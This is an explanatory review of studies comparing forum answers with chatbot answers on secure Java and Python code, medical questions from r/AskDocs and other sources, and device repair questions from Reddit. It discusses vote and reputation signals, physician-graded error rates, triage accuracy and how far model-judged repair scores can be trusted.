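Chen and colleagues tested whether Stack Overflow's votes, acceptance marks and reputation points would have warned readers about insecure code. They looked for Java security code that appeared nearly unchanged in at least two places on the site, and labelled it by hand against a fixed list of insecure practices. They found 785 secure answers and 644 insecure ones.

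The 45% rate of insecure answers does not apply to Stack Overflow as a whole, because most code has little to do with security. Verdi, Sami and colleagues (2019), in *An Empirical Study of C++ Vulnerabilities in Crowd-Sourced Code Examples*, reviewed 72,483 C++ snippets that programmers had reused on GitHub and found only 99 vulnerable ones.

Askers had accepted 38% of the secure answers and 37% of the insecure ones, so acceptance was practically useless as a sign that an answer was secure.

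"Trusted users", who have at least 20,000 reputation points, wrote 208 of the answers, and 71 of those (34%) were insecure. (The paper also gives the figure as 26 of 72, or 36%.) Chen and colleagues concluded that readers cannot rely on reputation. This is a little too harsh if the larger count is right, because 47% of other users' answers were insecure. But a one-in-three chance of insecure code is still far too high to justify copying an answer because of its author's reputation. *Stack Overflow Meets Replication* (Jallow and Bugiel, 2025) repeated an older study of Python answers with newer data and again found no significant link between reputation and insecure code.

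The insecure answers had a mean score of 14 and the secure ones 5, but a test comparing the answers' ranks found no difference (p = 0.97). A few very popular insecure answers probably pulled up the average, so the difference in means is not good evidence that voters preferred insecure code. The typical insecure answer scored about as well as the typical secure one, so readers can't rely on the score to identify secure code.

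Some of these votes also came before the code's weaknesses were known. Four of the 17 insecure answers from 2008 and 2009 used version 1.0 of TLS, the protocol that protects web connections. Chen and colleagues date the discovery of that version's weaknesses to 2011 or 2012, and the votes stayed on the page afterwards.

### Whether views explain the higher scores

The insecure answers had almost three times the score of the secure ones, and a larger readership may explain only part of that gap. Threads with insecure answers averaged 36,508 views, against 18,713 for those with secure answers. If votes were proportional to views, the insecure answers would have had about twice the score.

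Dividing the mean score by the mean number of views gives 0.38 points per thousand views for insecure answers and 0.27 for secure ones. So views could account for much of the gap but apparently not all of it. Chen and colleagues' averages allow the same calculation for each kind of code:

| Kind of code | Secure: points per 1,000 views | Insecure: points per 1,000 views |
|---|---|---|
| SSL/TLS (secure connections) | 0.33 | 0.48 |
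| Symmetric encryption (one shared key) | 0.31 | 0.42 |
| Asymmetric encryption (a public and a private key) | 0.42 | 0.84 |
| Hashing | 0.24 | 0.19 |
| Random numbers | 0.97 | 0.37 |
| All | 0.27 | 0.38 |

The insecure answers did better in three categories and worse in two, though the last category contained only about 2% of the answers. This does not look like a general preference for insecure code.

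The calculation is also crude. It divides one average by another instead of averaging the ratios for individual answers, and a few famous threads can dominate both averages. The published scores are rounded to whole numbers, and one of them is only 5, so rounding could noticeably change the ratio. Views are counted for the whole thread, so they include people who never scrolled down to the answer. A popular answer may also bring visitors to the page, so dividing by views would remove part of the effect being measured. Someone with the original data could get a much better estimate by comparing answers within the same thread.

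### An answer that trusts every certificate

SSL/TLS had the worst record of the five categories, with 355 of its 505 answers (70%) insecure. The most repeated insecure snippet is dangerous but still satisfies the people who try it.

When a Java program opens a secure connection, it checks the server's certificate, a digital document that identifies the server's owner. Suppose a programmer is testing an app against a company server that issued its own certificate. Java does not recognise the issuer, so the connection fails with an error. The programmer asks on Stack Overflow how to get rid of the error.

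An answer suggests replacing Java's certificate check with one that does nothing, so the program accepts any certificate. The programmer pastes in the code, the error disappears and the app connects. The problem looks solved to the programmer, who accepts the answer, and others with the same error upvote it.

The app now also accepts a certificate made by an attacker. Somebody who controls the café's wifi can pose as the company's server, read the passwords that users send and pass everything on to the real server, so the app still works normally. The safe solution is to configure the app to trust that one company certificate, which takes more work and produces the same visible result.

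Chen and colleagues found 32 answers containing code like this, and askers had accepted 13 of them. One answer warned against using the code in a finished product, and another six had at least one comment about the danger. The remaining 25 had no warning anywhere on the page. Reading several threads could mislead a reader further, because the repeated code would seem well established.

Language models have made a similar mistake. *Do LLMs Consider Security?* (Sajadi, Le and colleagues, 2025) describes a Stack Overflow question about stray characters at the end of web addresses. The asker's Python code also contained `verify=False`, which switches off the certificate check. GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 all fixed the stray characters, but none mentioned the certificates.

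GPT-4, Llama 3 and Claude 3, which date from 2023 and 2024, usually didn't warn users about insecure code in their questions. Sajadi and colleagues gave the models 300 questions containing such code, without asking about security. For half of the questions, someone on Stack Overflow had pointed out the danger, and GPT-4 warned about it 40% of the time, Llama 3 28% and Claude 3 22%. For the other half, where nobody had, the models gave a warning only 12% to 17% of the time. The models may have learned some of their warnings from Stack Overflow comments, but the researchers had also rewritten the code in the second half to make it less familiar, which could have made the problems harder to spot.

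Warnings from the models usually explained more than those from forum users. The models' warnings gave the cause of the problem at least 91% of the time, compared with 82% for the forum's, many of which were short comments.

A comment can alert later readers to a vulnerability, but it rarely gets the code fixed. Jallow and Bugiel traced 687 Java snippets that earlier researchers had labelled insecure in 2016 and found that users had made only nine of them secure by 2023. Someone who copies the code without reading the comments therefore still gets the vulnerable version. Comments can also help a model. *SOSecure* (2025) describes a system that gives a model Stack Overflow discussions to consult, which significantly reduced the vulnerabilities in its code.

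## Medicine: chatbots against physicians on Reddit

No scanner can check medical advice the way CodeQL checks Java code, so researchers have mostly asked physicians to judge it, and the results depended heavily on the criteria. A chatbot did far better than volunteer doctors when the judges picked the reply they preferred, but only about as well when they looked for errors and possible harm.

### General medical questions

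Ayers and colleagues drew their 195 exchanges at random from r/AskDocs in October 2022, before ChatGPT's release, so none of the physicians could have used it to write a reply. The researchers collected ChatGPT's replies on December 22 and 23. Evaluators from fields such as paediatrics, geriatrics and oncology then compared the two sets of replies.

On the five-point quality scale, ChatGPT averaged 4.13 and the physicians 3.26. The evaluators rated 27% of the physicians' replies below "acceptable", compared with under 3% of ChatGPT's. The gap in empathy was wider, with ChatGPT averaging 3.65 and the physicians 2.15.

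In one published example, someone who had swallowed a toothpick asked about the risk of dying. The physician replied that after two to six hours it had probably reached the intestines, where it would be hard to retrieve. The physician added that many people swallow toothpicks and even razor blades without trouble, but that a stomach ache would be a reason to go to an emergency room and mention the toothpick.

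ChatGPT's reply was about three times as long. It said the worry was natural and explained that wood is not toxic. It added that a toothpick can puncture the gut, but that a dull one only 2 cm long probably would not. It advised contacting a health care provider about any abdominal pain, vomiting or difficulty swallowing. All three evaluators preferred this reply, and they rated its quality 4.67, compared with 3.33 for the physician's.

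But ChatGPT's reply also contained the most doubtful advice in the exchange. It said that if the person had no symptoms, it was "safe to assume" the toothpick had already passed through. A lack of symptoms doesn't show that, and by the physician's estimate the toothpick was probably still in the intestines. ChatGPT also left out the advice to mention the toothpick at the hospital. Someone who developed a stomach ache two days later might conclude from the reply that the toothpick was gone, and not mention it.

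The evaluators did not always prefer the reply with the higher quality score. For a question about a head injury, all three preferred ChatGPT's reply, but the physician's scored higher on quality (4.67 against 4.33). The physician had listed eight warning signs and told the person to rush to an emergency room if any appeared within 24 hours. For a question about a lingering cough, only one of the three preferred ChatGPT's reply, although it had the higher quality score.

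### What the r/AskDocs study left out

Ayers and colleagues acknowledge that nobody separately checked the replies for accuracy or invented information. The evaluators could consider errors when rating quality, but they did not check each claim. They also co-wrote the paper.

The physicians were unpaid volunteers answering strangers without access to their medical records. A quarter of their replies were 17 words or shorter. A low rating for such a reply may reflect how little time the physician spent on it more than what the physician knew. But length does not fully explain the preference for ChatGPT, because the evaluators still chose it 62% of the time when the physician's reply was among the longest quarter.

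The study also excluded replies from nurses and ordinary Reddit users. Ayers and colleagues expected physicians to write the best answers, so this made the comparison harder for ChatGPT. The 78.6% therefore applies only to the comparison with physicians' replies, not to a typical Reddit thread, where a reader may find a physician's reply next to several from people without medical training.

The study's reasons for using Reddit were mainly practical. ChatGPT did not meet the requirements of HIPAA, the US law on the privacy of health information, so the researchers could not give it messages from real clinics. Removing identifying details might have changed the questions. Public posts also allowed others to repeat the work, and according to media reports, some physicians were already using chatbots without evidence of how well they worked.

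They proposed a fairly cautious use, in which a chatbot would draft replies to patients' messages and a clinician would edit them before sending. The ratings are reasonable evidence for this, since a clinician could remove the line about the toothpick. The ratings are much weaker evidence about people who ask a chatbot directly, because nobody edits the reply before they act on it.

### Cancer questions

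Chen, Parsa and colleagues (2024), in *Physician and Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Responses to Cancer Questions From Social Media*, tried to remove the difference in length between chatbot and physician replies. They gave 200 cancer questions from r/AskDocs to GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and an early version of Anthropic's Claude, and instructed each to keep to 125 words, the average length of the physicians' replies. The chatbots' replies averaged 136 words for GPT-3.5, 140 for GPT-4 and 198 for Claude.

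Six cancer specialists (two radiation oncologists, two medical oncologists and two palliative care physicians) judged the replies, with three rating each reply. The forum's answers came from other physicians, who were verified but not necessarily oncologists. The specialists gave a separate score for medical accuracy, which Ayers and colleagues' evaluators did not.

| Rating out of 5 | Physicians | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude |
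|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical accuracy | 3.16 | 3.31 | 3.57 | 3.55 |
| Completeness | 2.89 | 3.21 | 3.53 | 3.66 |
| Overall quality | 3.00 | 3.25 | 3.52 | 3.56 |
| Empathy | 2.43 | 3.17 | 3.28 | 3.62 |

GPT-4 and Claude had a clear lead in accuracy, while GPT-3.5's lead was not statistically significant. Each score is an overall impression, so an answer could get a 3 because it was vague throughout or because it was good apart from one dangerous sentence. The two answers would affect a patient very differently.

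In the cancer study, GPT-3.5 led the physicians in overall quality by 0.25 points, compared with 0.87 in Ayers and colleagues' study. The similar lengths of the chatbot's and physicians' answers probably explain much of the difference. But the questions and judges also differed, and the physicians in the cancer study wrote more than twice as much on average as those in Ayers's.

### Eye questions, graded for errors and harm

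Bernstein, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Comparison of Ophthalmologist and Large Language Model Chatbot Responses*, asked experts specifically about incorrect content and harm. Their 200 questions came from the Eye Care Forum, where ophthalmologists affiliated with the American Academy of Ophthalmology answered the public between 2007 and 2016. Eight other ophthalmologists reviewed the answers. For each question, four saw the human answer and the other four saw GPT-3.5's.

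| Reviewers' judgement | GPT-3.5 | Ophthalmologists |
|---|---|---|
| Incorrect or inappropriate content of little clinical significance | 18.0% | 19.1% |
| Incorrect or inappropriate content of great clinical significance | 4.6% | 5.5% |
| Potentially or definitely harmful | 13.5% | 16.0% |
| Possible harm severe, such as a threat to sight | 2.9% | 3.4% |
| Opposed to medical consensus | 6.1% | 7.8% |

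None of these differences is statistically significant, but that does not prove the two sources are equally safe. The results are compatible with GPT-3.5's answers containing incorrect content anywhere from about 23% less often to 10% more often than the ophthalmologists' answers. The true uncertainty is larger than this range, because the calculation treats four reviews of the same answer as independent.

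The figures for the ophthalmologists are valuable because most comparisons never grade the human answers for errors. In about a quarter of their reviews of the ophthalmologists' answers, reviewers found something incorrect or inappropriate, even though the ophthalmologists had been certified for a median of about 31 years. Bernstein and colleagues had also removed answers that mentioned outdated treatments, so the human error rate was probably lower than it would be across the forum's full archive.

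The chatbot also had help from its prompt, which told it to be empathetic, to write as a human and to refer the patient to an ophthalmologist if it was not highly confident. An ordinary user would not add such instructions. The instructions made the blinding more effective, since the reviewers identified the source correctly only 61% of the time and called 40% of the human answers "definitely" AI-written.

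One of GPT-3.5's errors was in an answer about a patient whose eye seemed smaller after cataract surgery. The answer was that removing a cataract can shrink the eye. The correct explanation was that the eyelid can droop after the operation and make the eye look smaller. A patient would struggle to spot this error because the false explanation fits what they see in the mirror.

### What people do with the advice

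*CARE-Bench* (2026) cites a poll in which 32% of US adults had used AI chatbots for health information in the past year. Of those, 41% said a major reason was to help them decide whether to see a doctor. These users must describe the problem well enough to get an accurate answer, and the answer helps only if they then act on the right part of it.

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 1,298 adults in the UK. The researchers registered their plan before collecting the data, which makes it harder to pick out favourable results afterwards. Participants read up to two of ten scenarios, which ranged from a common cold to bleeding around the brain. For each scenario, they chose one of five courses of action, from self-care to calling an ambulance, and named the medical conditions they had considered.

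Three doctors had agreed on the right course of action for each scenario. Four others, who had not seen the intended answers, listed the relevant conditions. The study randomly assigned participants to GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ (a model that searches the web) or a control group, which could use whatever they normally would at home. Most of the control group used a search engine or went straight to a trusted website, usually the National Health Service's.

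Given the full text of the scenarios, the models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right course of action 56.3% of the time. Participants using the same models named a relevant condition less than 34.5% of the time and chose the right course of action less than 44.2% of the time. The control group was about as good as these participants at choosing a course of action and significantly better at naming a condition, with 1.76 times the odds. Still, more than half of the control group's answers contained no relevant condition.

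In the transcripts, the models named a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of conversations, well below their score when given the full text. Participants often left out important symptoms. In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the first message contained only part of the information, and in nine of those 16 the participant never supplied the rest.

The second loss was slightly larger. Roughly half of the participants who received a correct suggestion left it out of their final answer. The models offered 2.21 conditions per conversation on average, of which 34% were correct, and participants were barely better than chance at picking the correct ones.

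Small differences in wording could also change the advice substantially. Two participants described the symptoms of bleeding around the brain in very similar messages. One got the correct advice to seek emergency care, and the other got advice to lie down in a dark room.

The trial used models from 2024 and imaginary illnesses, so it may not predict how a frightened patient would do with a current model. Bean and colleagues think newer models would score higher on medical tests but are unsure whether people would benefit. The trial also did not compare chatbots with a forum. People posting on r/AskDocs also have to decide which symptoms to mention, although the posts in Ayers and colleagues' sample averaged 180 words, enough for a fair amount of medical history.

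### Errors of newer models

Munnangi and Savage (2026), in *ThReadMed-QA*, tested newer models on 238 r/AskDocs threads in which the patient had asked at least two follow-up questions. GPT-4o judged each of the 948 answers against a verified physician's. GPT-5, from 2025, did best of the five models, with 41.2% of its answers judged fully correct, 47.5% partially correct and 11.3% wrong.

The middle category consists largely of omissions. An answer with no factual errors fell into it if it lacked one warning or one important recommendation that the physician had given, or if it was too reassuring or too general. By this measure, GPT-5 left out something the physician had included, or was too vague about it, much more often than it gave dangerously false advice or misjudged the problem.

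The 41% figure is not a reliable measure of how often GPT-5 gives good medical advice. The reference answers were forum replies averaging 62 words, compared with 386 for GPT-5's answers, and some of them were probably incomplete or wrong. Munnangi and Savage have also not yet checked the judge's scores against physicians' scores.

GPT-5 did worse as the conversations went on, falling from 75 points out of 100 on the first question to 59 on the second follow-up. To test whether its early mistakes had caused the later ones, the researchers replaced its earlier answers with the physician's, but its score on the second follow-up fell further, to 50. They concluded that the follow-up questions themselves are harder. The physicians' later replies may also be harder to match, because a physician sometimes answers a "thank you" with a new warning.

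Draelos, Afreen and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions*, had physicians label the faults in 888 answers from four chatbots of late 2024. The most common fault was failing to ask a necessary question. When asked what to do about a child who had swallowed a penny, GPT-4o did not check that the object really was a penny. If it had been a button battery, the child would have needed an emergency procedure to remove it.

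The physicians found problems in 22% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers and 43% of Llama's. They considered 5% of Claude's answers unsafe, compared with about 13% of GPT-4o's and Llama's. Some of these answers contained plainly false advice, such as Gemini's recommendation to feed a baby milk expressed from a breast affected by herpes, which could infect and kill the child. The chatbots also omitted important information at similar rates, in 18% to 22% of their answers.

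These questions came from web searches, not a forum, and were very short ("How do you treat white patches?"). A typical r/AskDocs post gives much more detail, so a model answering one has less need to ask for more. Only one person reviewed each answer. Draelos and colleagues did not test any physicians, but guess that far fewer than 5% of physicians' answers would be unsafe. That is plausible for a doctor who knows the patient, but looks too optimistic for volunteers on a forum, given that reviewers found possible harm in 16% of their reviews of the eye specialists' answers, though the two studies defined harm differently.

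Models from 2026 still often give advice before the patient has answered any questions. In *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late*, Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues (2026) wrote four conversations that begin with a vague message and later reveal a danger, and tested each on three models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. In nine of the 12 resulting conversations, the first reply included self-care advice. Eight of the 12 first replies also asked at least three useful questions, so the models often gave advice and asked questions in the same reply.

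One patient reported vomiting and suspected food poisoning. None of the three models asked about chronic illness or regular medicines in its first reply. The patient had diabetes and had skipped an insulin injection, which can cause a life-threatening build-up of acids in the blood. Once the patient revealed this, all the models recognised the danger and recommended urgent care. They had the necessary knowledge, but it would not have helped a patient who closed the chat after reading about bland foods.

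A short instruction to ask questions before advising stopped the early self-care advice in all 12 conversations. However, only one of the three models then asked the vomiting patient about major medical conditions, and none asked specifically about diabetes. The study used four invented cases and ran each once, so it can show that this failure happens but not how often. Hua and colleagues also did not give doctors the same opening messages.

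Patients sometimes ask the wrong question because they have assumed something false. In *MedRedFlag*, Sambara, Mishra and colleagues (2026) collected 1,103 r/AskDocs questions in which a verified clinician had corrected a false assumption and then answered a different question from the one asked, and they tested models on 100 of these. GPT-5 addressed a false assumption in 88% of cases but still provided what the patient had asked for in 73%. The figures for Claude Opus 4.5 were 78% and 60%.

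In an example modelled on these posts, a 67-year-old woman who takes insulin wanted to remove a splinter from a red, injured toe. GPT-5's reply included a warning that infections spread quickly in diabetic feet and that she should not remove the splinter herself if the toe was red, followed by instructions for removing it. A careful reader would stop at the warning, since the woman had said the toe was red, but such corrections can be brief. A physician examined ten replies in which GPT-5 had corrected an assumption, and in three of them the correction took up 5% of the text or less.

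Even when Sambara and colleagues listed the false assumptions in the prompt, GPT-5 gave the requested information 60% of the time and Claude 33%. They suggest that training rewards models for answering the question as asked, which seems likely, though they did not test it.

These percentages apply only to 1,103 cases, about 3% of 33,090 exchanges, which the researchers chose because a clinician had redirected the patient. This selection guarantees clinicians a perfect record in the sample. It is unknown how often other physicians on the forum let a false assumption pass.

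Estimates of how often chatbots understate the urgency of a case vary widely. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* covers the consumer health tool that OpenAI launched in January 2026. The tool recommended too little urgency in 52% of emergencies, sending people with conditions such as impending respiratory failure to an appointment in one or two days. In *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* (2026), which concerns breathing problems, ChatGPT-5.5 made this mistake in four of 50 high-risk responses, Gemini 3.5 Flash in eight and Grok 4.1 in 11.

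The choice of cases probably explains much of the difference. ChatGPT Health dealt correctly with strokes and severe allergic reactions, which are widely known emergencies, but failed on less obvious ones, so a test with many textbook emergencies would have made it look much safer. Its advice also changed, mostly towards less urgent care, when a friend or relative in a borderline case played down the symptoms.

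A low rate of missed emergencies can also come from excessive caution. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026), GPT-4o and GPT-5 recognised all 28 cases in the most urgent category. But they chose the right level of urgency in only 42% and 46% of cases overall, and on average they overstated it. Some patients following their advice would have gone to an emergency department unnecessarily.

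### Verified labels and second opinions

Moderators on r/AskDocs check credentials and prohibit pseudoscientific advice, paid answers and AI-generated content. The verified label should help readers avoid the worst home remedies, but none of these studies measured how much more accurate labelled replies are than unlabelled ones. The label also cannot show that a particular answer is right. Everyone who answered on the Eye Care Forum was a known specialist, and their answers still had a substantial error rate.

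Patients also can't count on a verified reply, particularly after the first one. Munnangi and Savage found 9,741 threads in which a patient had asked at least two follow-up questions, and 42% of all the questions in them had no usable reply from a verified professional. A patient who did not understand the advice, or whose symptoms had changed, could easily be left waiting. A chatbot would have answered every time, though its later answers tended to be worse.

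Other doctors could correct a mistaken reply, but this seems to happen rarely. Only 13 of Ayers and colleagues' 195 exchanges (about 7%) had a second reply from a physician, and those replies appeared to be incidental, such as when somebody answered a post that already had an answer. The forum marks answered questions, which saves volunteers' time but may discourage them from checking each other's work. With so few second replies, the absence of a correction is very weak evidence that the first reply was right.

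## Repair: models on questions from Reddit repair forums

Bad repair advice is often harder to undo than bad advice about code. A programmer can usually restore yesterday's version of a file, but someone who punctures a phone battery or overwrites the only copy of their photos can't reverse the damage. Rahman and colleagues have published the most detailed test of how models handle repair questions, but did not test the forums' own answers.

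### How the test worked

Of the 991 questions, which came from eight Reddit forums, 350 were about recovering lost data, 335 about phones and 306 about computers. Rahman and colleagues ranked posts by comments and upvotes, chose among them by hand and edited each one to stand alone. They also cut personal stories and dropped posts that made no sense without a photo, so the models answered tidier questions than forum users did.

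Six models from 2025 and early 2026 answered every question in English and again in Bangla (Bengali). The model judge, GPT-5.4 mini, scored each answer from 1 to 5 on correctness, completeness (whether it included the important steps) and practicality (whether a non-expert could follow it). It also labeled each answer safe or unsafe. It had the technician's reference answer only when scoring correctness.

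### The scores

OpenAI's GPT-5.4 did best overall. Its highest score, 0.84 out of 1, was for data recovery in English, but this is an average of all four criteria and makes the answers sound more accurate than they were. Averaging its published scores over all the questions in each subject gives these results for English:

| GPT-5.4, in English | Data recovery | Computers | Phones |
|---|---|---|---|
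| Correctness (1–5) | 3.4 | 3.4 | 3.3 |
| Completeness (1–5) | 4.8 | 4.6 | 4.4 |
| Practicality (1–5) | 3.8 | 3.7 | 3.4 |
| Answers judged safe | 96% | 88% | 75% |

The best model averaged between 3 and 4 on the judge's scale for correctness. A 3 means that an answer is partly accurate but misses important technical points, and a 4 means that it is accurate apart from small gaps.

Phone repair was the hardest subject for almost every model. GPT-5.4's answers about phones were nearly as correct as its other answers. Most of the drop in its score was in safety and practicality, probably because phone repair involves glued-in batteries and tiny connectors that a beginner can easily damage.

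The differences between models were also much larger for safety than for correctness:

| Phone questions, in English | Correctness (1–5) | Judged safe |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 3.3 | 75% |
| DeepSeek 3.2 | 3.0 | 57% |
| Qwen 3.6 | 2.9 | 22% |
| Claude 4.6 | 2.7 | 18% |
| Gemini 3.1 | 2.6 | 13% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 2.3 | 47% |

Claude, Gemini and Qwen scored below 0.25 for safety on phone repair questions in both languages. Llama was the least correct of the six models, but the judge considered its answers safe more than twice as often as those of Claude, Gemini and Qwen. Llama also combined low correctness with fairly high safety on data recovery, which Rahman and colleagues attribute to cautious answers that contained less information. Answers with little detail give a judge little to call dangerous, but they also don't help the user much.

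Answers in Bangla were usually worse. The share of GPT-5.4's phone answers judged safe fell from 75% to 47%, and the six models' average correctness on data recovery fell from 2.86 to 2.48. There were exceptions, such as Qwen's computer advice, which the judge found slightly more practical in Bangla. Some of the drop could come from the judge, which may be less reliable in Bangla. The questions were also translations, so they may not match how Bangla speakers describe a broken phone.

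### What the models got wrong

Rahman and colleagues read low-scoring answers and compared many of them with the technicians' answers. They describe the errors without counting them, so it is unclear which were most common.

On data recovery, GPT-5.4 sometimes recommended software before dealing with a physical fault, or suggested a disk-repair tool before the owner had copied the drive. It also failed to distinguish properly between kinds of storage. A deleted file is often easier to recover from a hard drive than from a solid-state drive, which may erase the freed space automatically.

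On phones, it was weak at finding faults on the circuit board. It often overlooked continuity testing (checking with a meter whether current can pass between two points) and repairs such as running a thin wire around a broken connection. It also described hazardous battery work without making clear where an amateur should stop. Claude's low safety scores came largely from missing warnings, especially about batteries, liquid damage and opening the device.

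On computer repair questions, GPT-5.4 confused faults with similar symptoms and wrote long checklists full of commands without identifying the best first step. In some cases, replacing the machine was the sensible advice, but GPT-5.4 didn't suggest it.

GPT-5.4 did better on encrypted drives, loose connectors and faults that a person can find by looking or with simple electrical measurements.

Rahman and colleagues also identify Face ID, Apple's face-recognition system, as a recurring weakness, and suggest that models struggle with it because Apple restricts access to its repair tools and documentation. That could well be true, but their scores don't show it clearly. On the 11 Face ID questions in English, GPT-5.4 averaged 3.5 for correctness, a little above its average for phones, and the other models were close to their averages.

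### A clicking hard drive

A step can be correct in itself and still destroy data if it comes too early. Suppose that someone's only copy of their family photos is on an external hard drive. The drive starts clicking, and Windows reports that the file system, the index of where each file is stored, is damaged. A chatbot suggests three steps:

1. Run CHKDSK, the Windows tool that repairs file systems.
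2. Copy the drive to a new one.
3. If that fails, send the drive to a recovery lab.

Each step is good advice for some drives. CHKDSK often fixes an index damaged by unplugging a healthy drive too soon. But repeated clicking often means that the heads, which read the spinning disks, can't find their position. A damaged head can scrape the surface that holds the data, so running the drive any longer puts the data at risk.

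CHKDSK may keep such a drive running for hours, and by step 3 the lab might receive a drive with scratched disks. CHKDSK also writes to the drive, so if the heads misread part of the index, it may "repair" entries that were fine and lose track of the photos they pointed to. The copy made in step 2 would then include the new damage.

The safer order is almost the reverse. The owner should switch the drive off at once and decide whether the photos are worth a lab's fee. If they aren't, the owner can try to copy whatever is still readable, then run any repair tool on the copy.

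It is unclear whether the judge would have noticed this kind of mistake. The instructions for marking completeness covered whether an answer included enough important steps but did not mention their order. The largest group of data-recovery questions was about physical failure of hard drives, and the judge marked 93 of GPT-5.4's 96 answers to them as safe. When Rahman and colleagues read GPT-5.4's answers, they found that it sometimes recommended repair tools before copying the data. They don't say whether the judge had marked those answers as unsafe.

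### How far to trust the scores

The judge and the winning model, GPT-5.4, belong to the same family. Models can favour their own writing, which is why McCabe, Lukens and Huang (2026), in *Can LLM Agents Efficiently Identify Appliance Faults?*, used a judge that was not among the models they tested. GPT-5.4 also led on correctness, which the judge scored against a technician's answer, so favouritism is unlikely to explain its whole lead. But of the three five-point scores, its lead was widest on completeness, which the judge scored without a reference. Rahman and colleagues acknowledge that a model judge may be biased or miss technical details, and they did not check its scores against human experts' scores.

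Correctness scores were also only weakly correlated with the other scores. Across 11,892 answers, the rank correlation of correctness was 0.10 with safety, 0.11 with practicality and 0.17 with completeness, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means that both scores put the answers in the same order. Practicality and safety, both marked without a reference, had a correlation of 0.63.

These could be different qualities, since a correct repair may be impractical for a beginner. But it is hard to see why advice a technician would call wrong should be almost as likely to be safe as advice a technician would call right. The judge may have relied on its general impression of an answer whenever it had no reference. If so, the correctness scores, which are the least favorable to GPT-5.4, are the most trustworthy of the four.

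The prompt probably lowered the safety scores. It contained instructions to write "one concise paragraph with no bullets or headers" and to work with the information given, but no instruction to include warnings. The judge assessed whether the advice was safe for a non-expert, and answers often failed because they lacked a warning. A model that followed the instruction to be concise could therefore score lower than one that did not. Claude's safety score of 18% doesn't mean that 82% of its answers would have led to an accident. An ordinary user who set no limit on length might also have received more warnings.

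The reference answers may also contain popular mistakes from the Reddit comments that the technicians saw. The technicians were told to ignore incorrect comments, and the second expert in each subject revised only 31 of the 991 answers. The low number of revisions is only moderate evidence that the answers were good, because approving a plausible answer is easier than working one out.

### The missing comparison with the forums

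Nobody scored the Reddit comments, so the study has no human error rate and can't show whether someone with a broken phone should ask a model or post on r/phonerepair. Rahman and colleagues do say, without giving numbers, that some threads contained accurate advice, that others contained misleading or potentially unsafe suggestions, and that users often disagreed about the cause of a fault.

Scoring the comments against the existing reference answers would not be a fair test, because the technicians who wrote those answers may have borrowed from the comments. A better test would start with a random sample of posts, including those that nobody answered. Technicians who had not seen the thread would then grade the top comment, the whole thread and a model's reply to an ordinary prompt. They would grade the whole thread because a dangerous suggestion may have a correction right below it.

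The graders would mark false statements, missing warnings and steps in the wrong order, and judge what would happen to the device if a beginner followed the advice. With 200 questions, two graders for each item and the 25 minutes per answer that Kabir and colleagues needed, grading would take about 500 hours. In a smaller experiment, researchers could give beginners old phones and drives with known faults and count how many they repaired and how many they ruined.

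Including unanswered posts could change the result considerably. Kyle Wiens, iFixit's chief executive, wrote in a comment that between 30% and 60% of questions on the company's forum usually get an answer. A model somewhat less accurate than the forum might still help more people if its mistakes are not much more destructive.

### Appliances, cars and household wiring

Rahman and colleagues let models reply only once, but McCabe and colleagues gave models up to ten turns in a simulation of an espresso machine with nine possible faults. A model first received readings from eight sensors. On each turn, it guessed the fault, chose an action such as refilling the water tank, and chose a sensor to read next.

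The best of the 12 models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, was right on its first guess 61% of the time and, when given more turns, needed about 1.8 on average. The three open-weight models, from Nvidia's Nemotron series, were right on their first guess only 13% to 15% of the time, compared with 11% for random guessing. They also ran out of turns far more often than the others, although they would have finished within nine turns if they had never repeated a wrong guess. When the prompt listed the faults they had already ruled out, they ran out of turns in under 8% of attempts.

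The simulation made diagnosis easier by flagging each wrong guess immediately. At home, a person may discover a wrong guess only after buying and fitting a new part. The models also had accurate sensor readings from the start, whereas someone posting on a forum might report only that the coffee is cold. McCabe and colleagues did not test any people on the same task.

The evidence on cars comes mostly from companies in the trade. Scrap Car Comparison, a British vehicle-recycling firm, put questions about common faults to ChatGPT, Google's AI Overview and Microsoft's Copilot. ChatGPT gave the soundest and most detailed advice, according to Auto Express' *Car-tifical intelligence?*. WhichCar reports that a single workshop manager graded the answers for safety, legality, accuracy and usefulness, and was "very surprised" by their quality. Bodyshop Magazine's *Putting ChatGPT car fault diagnosis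 to the test* describes a similar test for the repair-booking company FixMyCar. ChatGPT diagnosed common faults accurately, but drivers were advised not to attempt the repairs at home.

In ConsumerAffairs' *More drivers are using AI for car repairs*, 64% of drivers who had used AI for a repair said it had led to a successful one, including 31% who succeeded on the first try. These results are self-reported, and a driver may count a repair as successful before a badly fitted part fails. Some of the repairs might also have gone just as well with a video or the owner's manual.

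A car manual allows a stricter test for missing warnings because it lists the warnings for each task. In *DeepTest Tool Competition 2026* (Sorokin, Vasilev and Pasini, 2026), four automated testing tools competed to find questions for which an assistant based on a car manual left out the manual's warnings. The contest shows how to find such failures, but it can't show how often an ordinary driver would encounter one, because the tools were searching for them.

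In a survey for HomeServe's *Over 12 million UK adults rely on AI to help them*, 23% of UK adults said they had used AI to look up instructions for home maintenance or repairs. The most common jobs included leaking taps and blocked drains, where a mistake can make a mess but is usually not fatal.

Wiring is more dangerous, and what an amateur may legally do depends on where they live. A customer in Queensland asked the chatbot of Bunnings, an Australian hardware chain, how to replace the plug on an extension cord. Internet Retailing reports that the chatbot gave six steps, although only a licensed electrician is allowed to do this work there. The state's Electrical Safety Office (2024) names this job as one to leave to an electrician. Bunnings said it had immediately strengthened its safeguards.

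People in Britain routinely change plugs themselves, so the same six steps might have been good advice there. A grader who checked only whether the instructions were technically correct would miss the problem. A volunteer on an international forum could make the same mistake. None of these tests of car or household repairs compared the chatbots with a forum.

### iFixit's rules for AI-written answers

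iFixit lets members use AI to write forum answers. iFixit's *Community Guidelines* say that it can produce a solid answer much faster than a person can type, but that members must check every such answer for accuracy and safety. The person who posts the answer is responsible for its facts. The guidelines also ask members to consider whether the text is too generic.

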